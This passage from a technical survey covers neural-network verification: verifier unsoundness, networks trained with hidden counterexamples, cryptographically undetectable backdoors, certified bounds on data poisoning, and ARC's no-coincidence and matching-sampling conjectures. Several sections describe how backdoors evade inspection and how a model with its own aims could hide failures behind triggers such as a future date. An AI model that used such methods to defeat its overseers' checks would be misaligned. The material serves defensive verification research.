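| GCP-CROWN | missed | caught | missed | missed | caught |
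| DeepPoly | missed | caught | caught | missed | caught |
| RefinePoly | missed | caught | caught | missed | missed |
| DeepZ | missed | caught | caught | missed | caught |
| RefineZono | missed | caught | caught | missed | solver error |

The Order 1 network misbehaves even in exact arithmetic, so a verifier that is correct for the exact network catches it. The Order 2 and Order 3 networks behave normally in exact arithmetic, so a verdict of "holds" is true of the exact network but false of some versions that could run. Szász and his co-authors attribute the successes on Order 2 to luck, since the verifiers that succeeded happened to use wider intervals or a different order of addition.

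Order 3 sets a very strict standard, because its bad behaviour did not appear in any of the eight environments Szász and his co-authors tried. A user who knows exactly which computer will run the network may not care about it. Knowing the computer also makes a sound check possible, because interval bounds are correct for a running network if the verifier uses the same order, number format and rounding rules. If the order can vary, the verifier has to cover the worst one, and they suspect that finding it is NP-hard. They do not offer a verifier that solves the problem.

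### Hidden counterexamples

Verifiers can also give false certificates because of ordinary programming errors, which are hard to notice when nobody knows the right answer. In the 2023 verification competition, the verifier Marabou reported that every property in one set of benchmarks held, and no other tool could find a counterexample. The claims later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

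Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, tested for such errors using networks with known but well-hidden counterexamples. They trained 26 small networks with a two-part loss. One part rewarded a wrong label at chosen points, and the other rewarded correct labels at the inputs that attacks found nearby. They then ran strong attacks, including one with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and kept only the 206 planted counterexamples that the attacks could not find. In the two networks where they measured this distance, the planted points lay on average less than 0.001 from inputs that the network labeled correctly, while the allowed change was 0.5 in one network and 0.2 in the other.

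Any verdict of "holds" on these 206 instances is false. The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 such verdicts. Two other leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, each gave ten in one of its two modes. Both relied on the same software library, which handled one type of layer wrongly. The library's developers fixed the error after Zhou and colleagues shared their test cases. The 2024 version of Marabou and the verifier PyRAT gave no false verdicts, although a tool that runs out of time also avoids giving one.

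The yearly competition has since adopted the idea. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a set in which every instance has a counterexample, so a claimed proof probably indicates a bug. Ladner and colleagues list a 2026 version that adds another type of network.

These networks were trained by gradient descent rather than constructed by hand, but unlike in ordinary training, the loss rewarded hidden failures. A network trained by gradient descent can therefore still be designed to defeat the check. Passing a strong attack is weak evidence of safety when the supplier may have trained the network to pass it.

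### Undetectable backdoors

A supplier might go further and hide the failure from anyone who inspects the weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could keep a secret key for altering any application slightly so that the classifier approves it. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on typical applications, but it learns little from this about how the classifier treats applications altered with the key.

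"Undetectable" has an exact meaning here. Let H be a network from the honest training procedure and B one from the company's procedure, with a size parameter n that grows with the problem. The backdoor is white-box undetectable if every efficient randomised algorithm A, given the complete network, satisfies

| Pr[A(H) = 1] − Pr[A(B) = 1] | ≤ negligible(n),

where a negligible quantity eventually falls below 1/nᵏ for every fixed k. Black-box undetectability is weaker, because A may run the network on inputs of its choice but cannot see the weights.

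The company controls the entire network it delivers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, whatever the training procedure, it can plant a backdoor that black-box queries can't efficiently detect, assuming only that one-way functions exist. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find a single input on which the altered network differs from the original, even with access to the weights. But inspecting the weights may reveal that the network contains a backdoor.

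The white-box theorem gives the company much less control. It concerns random Fourier features, a method that draws the hidden weights of a one-hidden-layer network with cosine activations at random and trains only the output weights. The company runs this procedure faithfully on the client's data and tampers only with the random numbers. Someone with the key can then flip the label of any input that is not extremely close to the decision boundary. If each input consists of d numbers, the flip changes at most about d^(1/c) of them, for any fixed whole number c. For a million numbers and c = 3, that is 100. Nobody can detect the tampering efficiently if certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard even for quantum computers. Much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers is based on these problems.

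Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a white-box backdoor for ReLU networks with one random hidden layer. It relies on a different assumption, that it is hard to find a large group of mutually connected points that someone has planted in a random graph.

### What a check on trained-looking networks would miss

An efficient verifier is one of the algorithms A in the definition, so it must return "holds" almost equally often on honest and backdoored networks. If the specification is local robustness around a typical input, with a radius large enough to include the change that the key makes, then every backdoored network violates it at almost every input. A verifier that certifies 90% of honest networks therefore also wrongly certifies about 90% of backdoored ones.

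Adding a test for whether a network looks trained doesn't help, because no efficient test can distinguish backdoored networks from honest ones. An efficient verifier that never gives a wrong verdict never returns "holds" on a backdoored network that violates the specification. Because it can't tell the two groups apart, it can then certify only a negligible share of the honest networks.

This is a stronger obstacle than the reduction from 3-SAT, because training may never produce the hard networks used in that reduction. Here the failure extends to networks from an honest training procedure, provided those networks are usually safe. If they usually violate the specification too, "violated" is the right verdict for both groups and the dilemma disappears. Goldwasser and colleagues cite some evidence that networks with random hidden layers resist attacks, but do not prove that honest random-feature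 networks are robust at the required radius. They state the consequence for an idealised training algorithm whose networks have no adversarial examples.

The theorem also does not stop a slow verifier from finding the backdoor by checking activation patterns. It covers networks whose hidden layer stays random, whereas developers usually train every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive gradient descent on all the weights. They also prove that any network has an equivalent of similar size that gradient descent leaves unchanged, whatever the loss, so a client cannot in general rely on further training to remove a backdoor.

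*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* gives a worst-case result for detecting backdoors in ReLU networks. Deciding whether a single trigger, with values from a finite list, can make such a network misbehave on every input in a region is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a class of problems about whether some choice works against every possible response. A polynomial number of ordinary robustness checks therefore cannot solve the problem unless several complexity classes that theorists believe to be different are equal. Like the older hardness proofs, this one doesn't show how hard the problem is for typical networks. The cryptographic theorem is more relevant to trained networks because its backdoored networks are made to resemble the output of a training procedure.

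A client can remove the white-box backdoor by supplying the random numbers used in training. Cryptographic methods let the company prove that it ran a given program on given data, including the client's random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The method also works only when the client knows which program to run and needs the company just for its computers.

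The client can also defend against a backdoor without trying to detect it, by averaging the network's output over random noise added to each input. This smooths away a backdoor that depends on small changes to the input. It fails if the backdoor uses changes larger than the noise, and stronger noise makes the network less accurate.

### An opponent who controls some of the data

Many developers run their own training program but collect data from the internet, where anyone can plant examples. An opponent who does this has much less control over the network than one who writes the weights. The developer's own program still trains the network, but on data slightly different from what the developer intended.

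In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) compute bounds on what such an opponent can achieve. They consider an opponent who can change a limited number of training examples by a limited amount, and one who can replace a limited number with anything. Either opponent may know every detail of training, including the starting weights and the order of the data.

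Their method follows training and keeps an interval for every weight, from θᴸ to θᵁ, that contains every value the opponent could cause. At the start, each interval is a single number. At each step, the program bounds the average gradient, Δ, over all weights in the current intervals and all permitted changes to the current batch of examples. With step size α, the new interval is

[θᴸ − αΔᵁ, θᵁ − αΔᴸ],

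where Δᴸ and Δᵁ are the lower and upper bounds on the gradient. If the opponent can insert arbitrary examples, the program must also clip each example's gradient, since a single example could otherwise move the weights without limit.

At the end of training, the intervals contain every network that the permitted manipulations could have produced. Sosnin and colleagues then bound the worst behaviour over all of these networks at once, including the success rate of a backdoor. The property being checked therefore quantifies over a limited set of models. Exact verification with uncertain weights is even harder than ordinary verification, so they use looser bounds. A certificate is always correct, but the method may fail to certify a safe training run.

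Long training runs are difficult because each step adds α(Δᵁ − Δᴸ) to the width of each weight's interval, so the intervals never shrink. Suppose clipping keeps each example's gradient between −1 and 1 for every weight, and the opponent can replace one example in each batch of 100. With a step size of 0.01, every interval grows by at least 0.0002 per step, reaching a width of at least 0.2 after 1,000 steps. A typical starting weight for a neuron with 784 inputs is only about 0.05. The growth also speeds up, because wider weight intervals allow a wider range of gradients.

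Sosnin and colleagues applied the method to data on household energy use, medical images and driving. These tasks are far smaller than training a large language model on internet text, which takes many steps and to which the opponent could contribute many examples. Other methods split the data into hundreds or thousands of parts, train a model on each and combine their predictions, which limits the influence of any one example. These methods require the developer to train differently, whereas Sosnin and colleagues analyse an existing training procedure.

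### The trained model as the opponent

Even without tampering, training might select a model that misbehaves only on inputs that are computationally hard to find. Such a model gets the same training loss as a safe one, so gradient descent does not favor the safe one. Adversarial training can make this worse, since it removes only the failures that a search can find. A capable model with its own aims could also hide its failures on purpose, like the Alignment Research Center's hypothetical system that misbehaves only when its input contains the solution to a cryptographic puzzle.

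Models like this can exist. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss work by Garg and colleagues on classifiers that have adversarial examples no efficient search can find. But the designers built the cryptography in deliberately. If hiding a failure doesn't lower the loss, gradient descent doesn't push the model toward a mechanism for hiding it. A check for a cryptographic signature would be especially unlikely to arise by accident, because a half-built one does nothing useful.

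This reply is convincing for a small image classifier, but less so for a general model that has learned arithmetic and can follow instructions. Checking a claimed factorisation of a large number, for example, takes only multiplication, however hard the factors were to find. A model with its own aims could use such skills to recognise a trigger, so training would not have to build a separate mechanism for it.

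An input that nobody can find during testing is harmless if it never occurs, but it may become available later, when somebody solves the puzzle or when an event happens that the testers could not imitate convincingly. Unlike the company in the bank example, the model would not need an accomplice with a key.

A better reply is that a verifier can look for the mechanism in the weights, or prove that none is there, instead of searching for the bad input. This may work against the black-box backdoors, because their mechanism may be visible to someone who reads the weights. The white-box backdoors prevent efficient verifiers from doing this, but only after a person has replaced the random numbers with specially prepared ones. Neither theorem shows that gradient descent with untampered random numbers would hide a mechanism so well. An argument for relaxing the model quantifier still has to rule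 out that possibility, and it cannot do so by citing the network's origin, since in this case the developer acted honestly.

### Which kinds of trust are enough

A verifier that sometimes errs is acceptable only if nobody is trying to exploit its errors. The developer must be able to trust the whole process that produced the weights, including the random numbers it used, and the model itself must not be acting to defeat the check. If some of the training data may have been manipulated, a guarantee for networks trained on clean data no longer applies, and the developer needs one that covers every network the manipulated data could produce.

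| Who has influence | What the user must trust | Which relaxation is justified |
|---|---|---|
| Only the developer, using ordinary training | Data, program and random numbers | Rare wrong verdicts, if the developer does not keep retraining until a network passes |
| An outside company that proves it ran the agreed program | Data, program, the proof and the client's own random numbers | The same |
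| Outsiders who contribute some data | Program, starting weights and a limit on the manipulated examples | Checking only the networks that training on permitted data could reach |
| A supplier who controls the weights or the random numbers | The verifier and its account of the computer that will run the network | "Unknown" verdicts, but no wrong ones |

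## Short explanations for surprising properties: the no-coincidence conjecture

Someone who wants a verifier to accept a safe network could also supply an explanation of why it is safe. Unless NP equals coNP, some safe networks have no short proof of safety, so any kind of short explanation that exists for every safe network must be weaker than a proof. One way to weaken it, proposed in the Alignment Research Center's computational no-coincidence conjecture, is to allow false acceptances as long as they are rare among random circuits. The conjecture is still open.

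### Gowers's principle

Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, asks why mathematicians feel sure of some unproved statements. One example is the claim that π is normal, meaning that every sequence of digits appears as often as it would in random digits. Nobody can even rule out that all the digits beyond some point are 0 or 1. Gowers argues that any bias would need a reason, and that almost every reason he can imagine would make the bias obvious within the first million digits.

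His argument starts with the no-coincidence principle: if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For instance, e^(π√163) is within 10⁻¹² of a whole number because it equals a series whose first two terms are the whole numbers 640320³ and 744, and whose other terms are tiny.

The reason for a surprising property does not have to be a proof. For example, primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave remainder 1. The Alignment Research Center points out that mathematicians understand heuristically why this should be true, but can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the unproved Riemann hypothesis.

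Gowers limits his principle to sufficiently natural statements. A claim about one particular circuit with thousands of gates is hardly natural in his sense, so the conjecture needs another criterion for an outrageous coincidence.

### Reversible circuits and the property P

A circuit is reversible if each gate permutes the possible values of the bits it acts on. Two reversible gates are the NOT gate, which flips one bit, and the Toffoli gate, which flips its third bit when the first two are both 1. A reversible circuit on 3n bits therefore permutes the 2³ⁿ bit strings, so no two inputs share an output.

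The Alignment Research Center suggests sampling random circuits with n² layers. Each layer randomly divides the 3n wires into groups of three and randomly permutes each group's eight possible values.

A circuit C has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. P is a specification like those used for neural networks. For n = 1, four of the eight three-bit strings end in 0, and P requires C to map all four to strings ending in 1. Of the 40,320 permutations of the eight strings, 4! × 4! = 576 satisfy P, or one in 70.

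For larger n, suppose that C behaves like a random permutation. There are 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros, and each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output ending in n zeros. Treating these events as independent, the probability that none of them happens is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 20, this is about 10 to the power −455,000. The distribution contains fewer than 10 to the power 80,000 different circuits of that size, so if they all behaved like random permutations, we would not expect even one of them to have P.

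Yet some circuits do have P. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones. This circuit is in the distribution, because one layer can flip the bits while the others leave them unchanged. The true probability of P is therefore far higher than the estimate, though still tiny. The circuit has P because of its structure, which the random-permutation model does not include.

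Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Center, uses this kind of count instead of naturalness. If it takes ten bits to specify a possibility, and each possibility should occur 1% of the time, then about ten of the 1,024 possibilities will occur by chance and need no special reason. The Center chose P so that no examples should occur by chance.

Researchers have proved only part of this. Gay, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits*, study a type of circuit that Gowers introduced in 1996. They prove that when each gate acts on neighbouring wires, the outputs for any small set of inputs are distributed almost exactly as they would be under a random permutation. *More Efficient k-wise Independent Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits via log-Sobolev Inequalities* (2024) has a similar result for gates on randomly chosen wires, a setup closer to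 the Center's distribution.

Pairwise near-independence is enough to show that P is rare. The expected number of forbidden input-output pairs is 2ⁿ, and its variance is also about 2ⁿ. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that there are none is at most about 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ)² = 2⁻ⁿ. This bound is much weaker than e^(−2ⁿ), but it is below one in a million for n = 20.

### The conjecture

According to the Alignment Research Center's conjecture, there is a polynomial-time verifier V that takes a reversible circuit C and an advice string π, the explanation, and meets two conditions:

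- For every C with P(C), there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, such that V accepts C and π.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits C, there is no such π.

The Center suspects that explanations can be much shorter than the first condition allows, with length almost proportional to circuit size.

Both conditions keep the worst case over inputs, because P still covers every input ending in n zeros. The first also keeps the worst case over circuits, because every circuit with P must have an explanation that V accepts, even if an opponent designed the circuit. The second relaxes the worst case over circuits. It limits how many random circuits V can wrongly accept, but doesn't guarantee that V will reject any particular circuit without P.

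| Demand on the verifier | Circuits with P | Circuits without P | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide P in polynomial time without an explanation | Accept all | Reject all | Possible exactly if P = NP |
| Check a short proof of P | All have an acceptable proof | None has one | Possible exactly if NP = coNP |
| Meet the no-coincidence conjecture | All have an acceptable explanation | Few random ones have one | Open |

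In the table's status column, "P = NP" refers to the complexity class P, not to the property.

The Center calls its conjecture a much weaker version of NP = coNP, and writes that changing 99% to 100% would make the two equivalent. Taken literally, that change would make the conditions contradict each other, because a few random circuits have P and must therefore have an explanation. The exact version must instead require that no circuit without P has an explanation. V would then check short proofs of a coNP-complete property, which is possible exactly when NP = coNP.

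This connection also makes the conjecture hard to refute. If NP = coNP, a perfect proof checker exists, and the conjecture is true because the property P is rare. A refutation would therefore prove that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP.

### Checking the reduction

The table relies on the fact that P is coNP-hard to decide, which the Alignment Research Center shows in a footnote. Let D be an ordinary circuit that takes n bits and outputs one bit. The question of whether some input makes D output 1 is NP-complete. The reduction builds a circuit C′ on three blocks of n bits:

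- If D(x) = 1, then C′(x, y, z) = (x, y, z).
- If D(x) = 0, then C′(x, y, z) = (x, y, z̄), where z̄ is z with every bit flipped.

C′ is reversible because it leaves x unchanged and running it twice restores the original input. When an input ends in n zeros, z = 0, and the output ends in n zeros if D(x) = 1 and in n ones if D(x) = 0. So P(C′) holds exactly when D(x) = 0 for every x, that is, when D is unsatisfiable.

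The last line of the footnote mistakenly states that P(C′) holds exactly when D is satisfiable. It should be "unsatisfiable". The construction is sound, and the corrected statement gives coNP-hardness. Deciding P is also in coNP, because a forbidden input-output pair is a short certificate that P fails.

C′ must compute D(x) with small reversible gates, but its only spare bits are those in y and z, which can hold any values. *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete* (Jordan, 2013) addresses a similar difficulty in deciding whether two reversible circuits agree on all their bits, including the work bits. It uses Barrington's theorem, which allows simple formulas to be computed in very little memory. The same method should work here because 3-SAT formulas are simple enough for the theorem.

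The reduction also shows how the conjecture could be true even if NP and coNP differ. V may accept every circuit that visibly has the form of C′ without checking whether D is satisfiable, because such circuits make up a negligible share of random ones. But its acceptance would then not indicate whether a particular C′ has P.

The Center gives another example where false acceptances seem inevitable. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n without any discernible pattern. Only 2ⁿ settings of the scrambled bits end in n zeros, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of still doing so afterwards. The expected number that do is 1, so the probability that none do, and the circuit has P, is about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept the 37% of such circuits that have P. Their only apparent structure is the untouched bits, which the other 63% also have, so V will presumably accept those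 circuits too.

### Two formulations that failed

The Alignment Research Center first considered ordinary circuits with n input bits and one output bit, and took "always outputs 1" as the surprising property. A verifier could meet the conditions without using an explanation by running the circuit on a few fixed inputs and accepting if every output was 1. If random circuits behaved like random functions, seven tests would be enough, because only one circuit in 128 would pass them all by luck.

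However, random circuits of this type do not behave like random functions. If two inputs produce the same values throughout a layer, they also produce the same values in every later layer. Under some natural distributions, most deep circuits compute a constant function, so it is not surprising for one to always output 1.

The second attempt used circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, and the property that the output is never all zeros. Testing for this property is impractical because a random function would output all zeros on about 2ⁿ of its 2²ⁿ inputs, so finding one would take about 2ⁿ tries. But deep circuits still merged different inputs, so the Center chose reversible circuits, which never do.

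Even then, the choice of gates matters. A commenter on the Alignment Research Center's post pointed out that a circuit made only of Toffoli gates always maps the all-zero string to itself, so it can never have P. The conjecture would be trivially true for such circuits, because a verifier that rejected everything would meet both conditions. The Center's distribution avoids this by using all 40,320 permutations.

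### Random neural networks instead of circuits

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, look for random neural networks that could replace the reversible circuits. Such networks must give nearly independent outputs on different inputs. Dunbar and Aaronson find that very wide networks do so exactly when the activation function σ is nonlinear and has mean zero over a standard Gaussian input.

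They track the correlation k between the values that two inputs produce in a layer. With suitably scaled random weights and no biases, the correlation in the next layer is

C(k) = E[σ(z₁)σ(z₂)] / E[σ(z)²],

where z₁ and z₂ are standard Gaussian numbers with correlation k. At k = 0, this equals (E[σ(z)])²/E[σ(z)²], which is zero only if σ has mean zero. In that case, the correlation between any two inputs that are not multiples of each other shrinks exponentially with depth.

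ReLU outputs are never negative, so their mean is positive. Two inputs with correlation 0.5 have a correlation of about 0.61 after one ReLU layer and 0.68 after two, and it keeps rising towards 1 with more layers. Deep random ReLU networks therefore have much the same defect as the Center's first circuits. Subtracting 1/√(2π) from each ReLU output makes the mean zero, and the correlation then falls from 0.5 to about 0.43 after one layer and 0.36 after two. Tanh outputs already have mean zero.

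Dunbar and Aaronson state a version of the conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. The surprising property is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made of 1s and −1s gives an output whose n numbers are all negative. As printed, about 37% of networks should have this property by luck, because each input has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of giving an all-negative output, which makes the expected number of such inputs about 1. The conjecture would require an accepted explanation for every network with the property, but it also requires that 99% of networks have none.

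An easy repair is to look only at the first n/2 outputs. The expected number of bad inputs then rises to 2^(n/2), and the estimated probability of having none falls to e^(−2^(n/2)). But the theorem does not prove that even this property is rare, because it guarantees only that the dependence between outputs is polynomially small, and an error of that size can be far larger than the probability being estimated. Dunbar and Aaronson acknowledge that reversible circuits are better in this respect because their dependence is exponentially small. They take no position on whether their conjecture is true.

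### Raising the 99%

The 99% figure is somewhat arbitrary, and the LessWrong user glauberdebona discusses an argument for raising it (*All of glauberdebona's Comments + Replies*). A circuit is a false positive if it lacks P but has an explanation that V accepts. That explanation and a forbidden input-output pair form a short certificate, so recognising false positives is in NP. Deciding whether P fails is NP-complete, so there is a reduction f that turns any circuit C into a circuit f(C) that lacks P exactly when C is a false positive.

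The new verifier requires two explanations, one for C and one for f(C). If C has P, it is not a false positive, so f(C) has P too and both explanations exist. If C is a false positive, f(C) lacks P and may have no acceptable explanation, in which case the new verifier rejects C.

If each round removes at least a tenth of the remaining false positives, 88 rounds reduce their share from 1% to below one in a million. This takes a lot of computation, because f can make circuits larger each time. If f squares their size, ten rounds multiply the exponent in the running time by 1,024, although the time is still polynomial for any fixed number of rounds.

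The argument assumes that each round removes a fixed fraction. Reductions tend to produce circuits with an obvious structure, like C′, and V may accept all of those. Hilton replied that he did not see why the assumption should hold. A stronger form of the assumption would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, and one of the conjecture's proponents doubts that such an equivalence would be easy to show.

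### Reasons for doubt

Many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false, according to the Alignment Research Center. One objection in the discussion of its post is that some mathematical facts have no explanation shorter than checking every case. Counting circuits partly answers this objection by giving a reason to think that a circuit with P has some special structure, but it does not show that the structure has a short description that a fast verifier can use.

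The Center has sampled small reversible circuits with P and could easily see why they had it. This is encouraging, but small circuits are unlikely to have P for complicated reasons. The Center also expects that, if the conjecture is true, the usual axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute it, because a proof would have to rule out that some circuit has P by luck. Researchers might still find a verifier that seems to work.

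The conjecture could also be true for uninteresting reasons. In an earlier test case about graphs with far more triangles than chance would produce, the Center found that the principle held, but only because the setting was too simple to be informative. *refuting NCP*, a set of informal research notes, suggests that the principle may hold in many simple systems for "dumb reasons" without holding in general. For reversible circuits, a verifier might succeed by accepting almost any circuit that doesn't look random, such as one with unusual proportions of different gates.

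Trained networks never look random, so a verifier that met the conjecture's conditions could accept every one of them, safe or unsafe, without exceeding its allowance for errors. A useful verifier would also need a limit on false acceptances among trained networks, which the conjecture does not provide.

The principle also doesn't guarantee an explanation when safety is unsurprising. Suppose a network takes 64-bit inputs and each input has an independent 2⁻⁷⁰ chance of triggering a forbidden output. The expected number of bad inputs is 1/64, so about 98% of such networks are safe by chance, and there may be nothing more to explain. Chance also explains why certain random 3-SAT formulas are almost always unsatisfiable, so the lack of a known fast way to prove them unsatisfiable is not a counterexample to the principle.

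The Center itself wants to explain a different surprising fact, that a trained network predicts its training data far better than a random network would. It wants explanations of such behaviour to estimate the risk of rare failures, and does not need people to be able to understand them. It uses reversible circuits only to test its belief that explanations exist. The Center says it might change its research direction if the conjecture proved false for a reason that bears on this belief.

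Even if the conjecture is true, it does not provide a way to find an explanation. Someone could use a secret to build a circuit with property P and then disguise the circuit, so that a short explanation existed but only the builder could supply it. Nobody starts with such an explanation for a trained network, and searching for one after training could take exponential time. The Center hopes to build the explanation during training instead.

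## Building an explanation alongside training

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants a second algorithm to write an explanation of a network while it trains, to avoid searching for one afterward. The plan depends on the matching sampling principle, a conjecture about estimating a network's average output. The usual method is to run the network on random inputs. The conjecture is that an algorithm with the right explanation can do at least as well in the same time by reasoning from the network's structure.

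The principle concerns averages over inputs, so such an estimate cannot prove that no bad input exists. ARC wants the estimates for adversarial training, where developers could use them to notice and reduce catastrophes too rare to show up in tests.

### The principle in two versions

A network M with weights θ takes a context c and an input x and outputs a number, for example 1 if it causes a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The task is to estimate the average output over random x in a given context. Averaging the network's output over N random inputs gives an estimate whose expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N.

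With ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is", the main version of the principle is:

- ∀ architecture M ∃ estimator G, such that
- ∀ setting of the weights θ ∃ explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that
- ∀ number of samples N, G meets three conditions.

The conditions are:

1. G takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed for N runs of the network.
2. E_c[ (G(θ, π, c, N) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])² ] ≤ E_c[ Var_x[M_θ(c, x)] ] / N, where E_c and E_x are averages over random contexts and inputs, and Var_x is the variance over inputs.
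3. G is "mechanistic", which roughly means that it reasons from the network's structure instead of generalising from samples.

The "train and explain" version replaces the second line with "∀ training algorithm ∃ explaining algorithm". The training algorithm turns a random seed into weights, and the explaining algorithm turns the same seed into an explanation in at most a constant multiple of the training time. The error in the second condition is then averaged over seeds as well as contexts.

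| | Main version | "Train and explain" version |
|---|---|---|
| Architectures | Every architecture | Every architecture |
| Weights | Every setting | Average over seeds, for every training algorithm |
| Explanation | Exists, but may be impossible to find | An algorithm writes it at a cost comparable to training |
| Contexts | Average | Average |
| Inputs | Average | Average |

The main version keeps the worst case over models. The "train and explain" version allows the estimator to fail on rare seeds. If a training algorithm produces a dangerous network for one seed in a million, being completely wrong about that network adds at most a millionth to the estimator's average squared error.

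The explanation can't just state the answer, because the average depends on the context. If the context is 64 bits long, there are 2⁶⁴ averages to estimate, far too many to list. The principle does not require accuracy in every context, because a context could encode a complicated program, and the explanation has to be written before the context is known.

Matching sampling would not by itself help with rare catastrophes. If a catastrophe has probability p, N samples typically give an error of about √(p/N). For p = 10⁻¹² and a million samples, this error is 10⁻⁹, a thousand times larger than p, so an estimator that returned 0 would be accurate enough to match sampling. The Alignment Research Center expects that an estimator able to match sampling on all networks would do much better on trained ones, because they have more structure to exploit. The plan's practical value depends on this expectation,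 which is not part of the principle.

### What structure could save

In the earlier example of a catastrophe that requires three independent one-in-a-million conditions, knowing the structure cut the number of runs from about 10¹⁸ to about 3 million. Three million runs give only a rough estimate. With a million runs per condition, there is a 75% chance that at least one condition never occurs, which makes the estimated probability of catastrophe zero. A hundred million runs per condition, or 300 million in total, would give each condition's probability to within about 10% and the product to within about 17%. Direct sampling would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ runs for the same accuracy.

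The saving depends on the three conditions being independent. If one hidden feature caused all three, the true probability would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion. The explanation therefore has to describe correctly how the conditions are related.

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) applies similar reasoning to a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers may be unable to write a newspaper from 2032 that convinces the model. But they could randomise the details they can't guess, such as the name of the president, so that a tiny share of the newspapers would be convincing. If ten details each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of looking right, that share is 10⁻³⁰. An estimator might find the neurons that detect these details and infer that the model behaves badly when they all fire together. Developers could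 then train against the behaviour without seeing a convincing newspaper.

This makes the testers' task easier, but they still have to think of a distribution that includes the trigger. If they randomise only newspapers and the trigger is a line of computer code, even a perfect estimate would miss it.

### What "mechanistic" means

The third condition has no formal definition. The Alignment Research Center describes a mechanistic estimator as one that finds the reason for an average, whereas sampling only provides evidence that there must be a reason. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, and an explanation gives no grounds for expecting any output but 0. The estimator runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator has to answer 100/2ⁿ, because it counts the 100 outputs it has computed and the explanation gives no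 grounds for expecting the other inputs to behave similarly. If the network does always output 1, the Center believes that a short explanation of this fact exists, and the estimator could use it.

A small logical circuit outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₂ and x₃ are both 1. For random bits, each pair is all 1s with probability 1/4, so treating the pairs as independent gives an estimate of 1/16 for the probability that the circuit outputs 1. The correct probability is 1/8, because both pairs include x₂. An explanation that included this shared bit would correct the estimate without running the circuit.

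Some facts have no deeper reason. For example, a circuit might ignore all but ten of its input bits and, by chance, output 1 on 49% of the 1,024 possible settings of those ten. The explanation should then identify the ten bits that matter, and the estimator should check the settings. The estimator may therefore run the network, but it needs a reason to generalise from the runs.

The lack of a definition for the third condition is a serious weakness. Ordinary sampling already meets the conditions on time and error, so all the content of the principle is in the third, and nobody can prove or refute the principle in general until someone defines that condition. Hilton says that ARC now finds few borderline cases but that outsiders cannot yet check its judgements against a formal rule. The problem matters less for particular algorithms, since anyone can measure whether one beats sampling.

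### What the training record adds

A network's finished weights determine its average output, but that average may be hard to work out from the weights alone. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a training algorithm that tries many random settings of the weights until it finds one whose average output happens to be far higher than one would expect from the network's structure.

For example, suppose each candidate network depends on ten input bits and its outputs on the 1,024 settings of those bits are like independent coin flips. Most candidates then output 1 on between 47% and 53% of the settings. The highest percentage among a million candidates is typically about 57.6%.

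Suppose an estimator is given this structure but not the fact that a search took place, and has time for 341 runs, about a third of the settings. Ones make up about 57.6% of the results, and the estimator has to default to 50% for the remaining settings. Its estimate is about 52.5%, roughly 5 percentage points too low. Random sampling with 341 runs would typically be off by less than 3 points, so it is more accurate than the mechanistic estimator.

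An explaining algorithm that tracked the search could fix this by recording that the network was selected for its high average. The estimator would have to assume that this record is true, because there is no short way to prove it from the weights. The Center thinks this is acceptable when the developer runs the explaining algorithm, since the accuracy guarantee already covers the whole process. Without that assumption, the estimator would need more time, by a factor the Center puts at the length of the weights. For a network with a billion weights, that is at least a billion times as long, which the Center does not expect to be feasible. Someone who receives a network and its explanation from a hostile supplier therefore can't rely on the explanation.

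The record could also expose a deliberate backdoor. Hilton notes that an estimator may have no efficient way to find a backdoor, so it may need advice that points it out. In the random-feature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, an accurate record would show how the company prepared its random numbers. Nobody can efficiently discover this from the weights.

### Earlier experiments on rare outputs

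Before ARC adopted the principle, Wu and Hilton tested ways to estimate the probability of rare outputs in small transformers, the type of network used in language models. Hilton describes the networks as having one to four layers and roughly a million parameters. The inputs were random sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words), each drawn independently. The "catastrophe" was the network ranking one particular token, such as "tree", as the most likely next token.

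The estimators were limited to about 100,000 runs, and the target probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The researchers ran each model about a billion times to learn the true probabilities.

Their best method based on the network's internals split the final hidden layer's values for each sampled input into two parts. It then paired every first part with every second part, assuming that the two parts are independent. With 100,000 samples, this gives ten billion combinations, which a sorting method can handle without listing them all.

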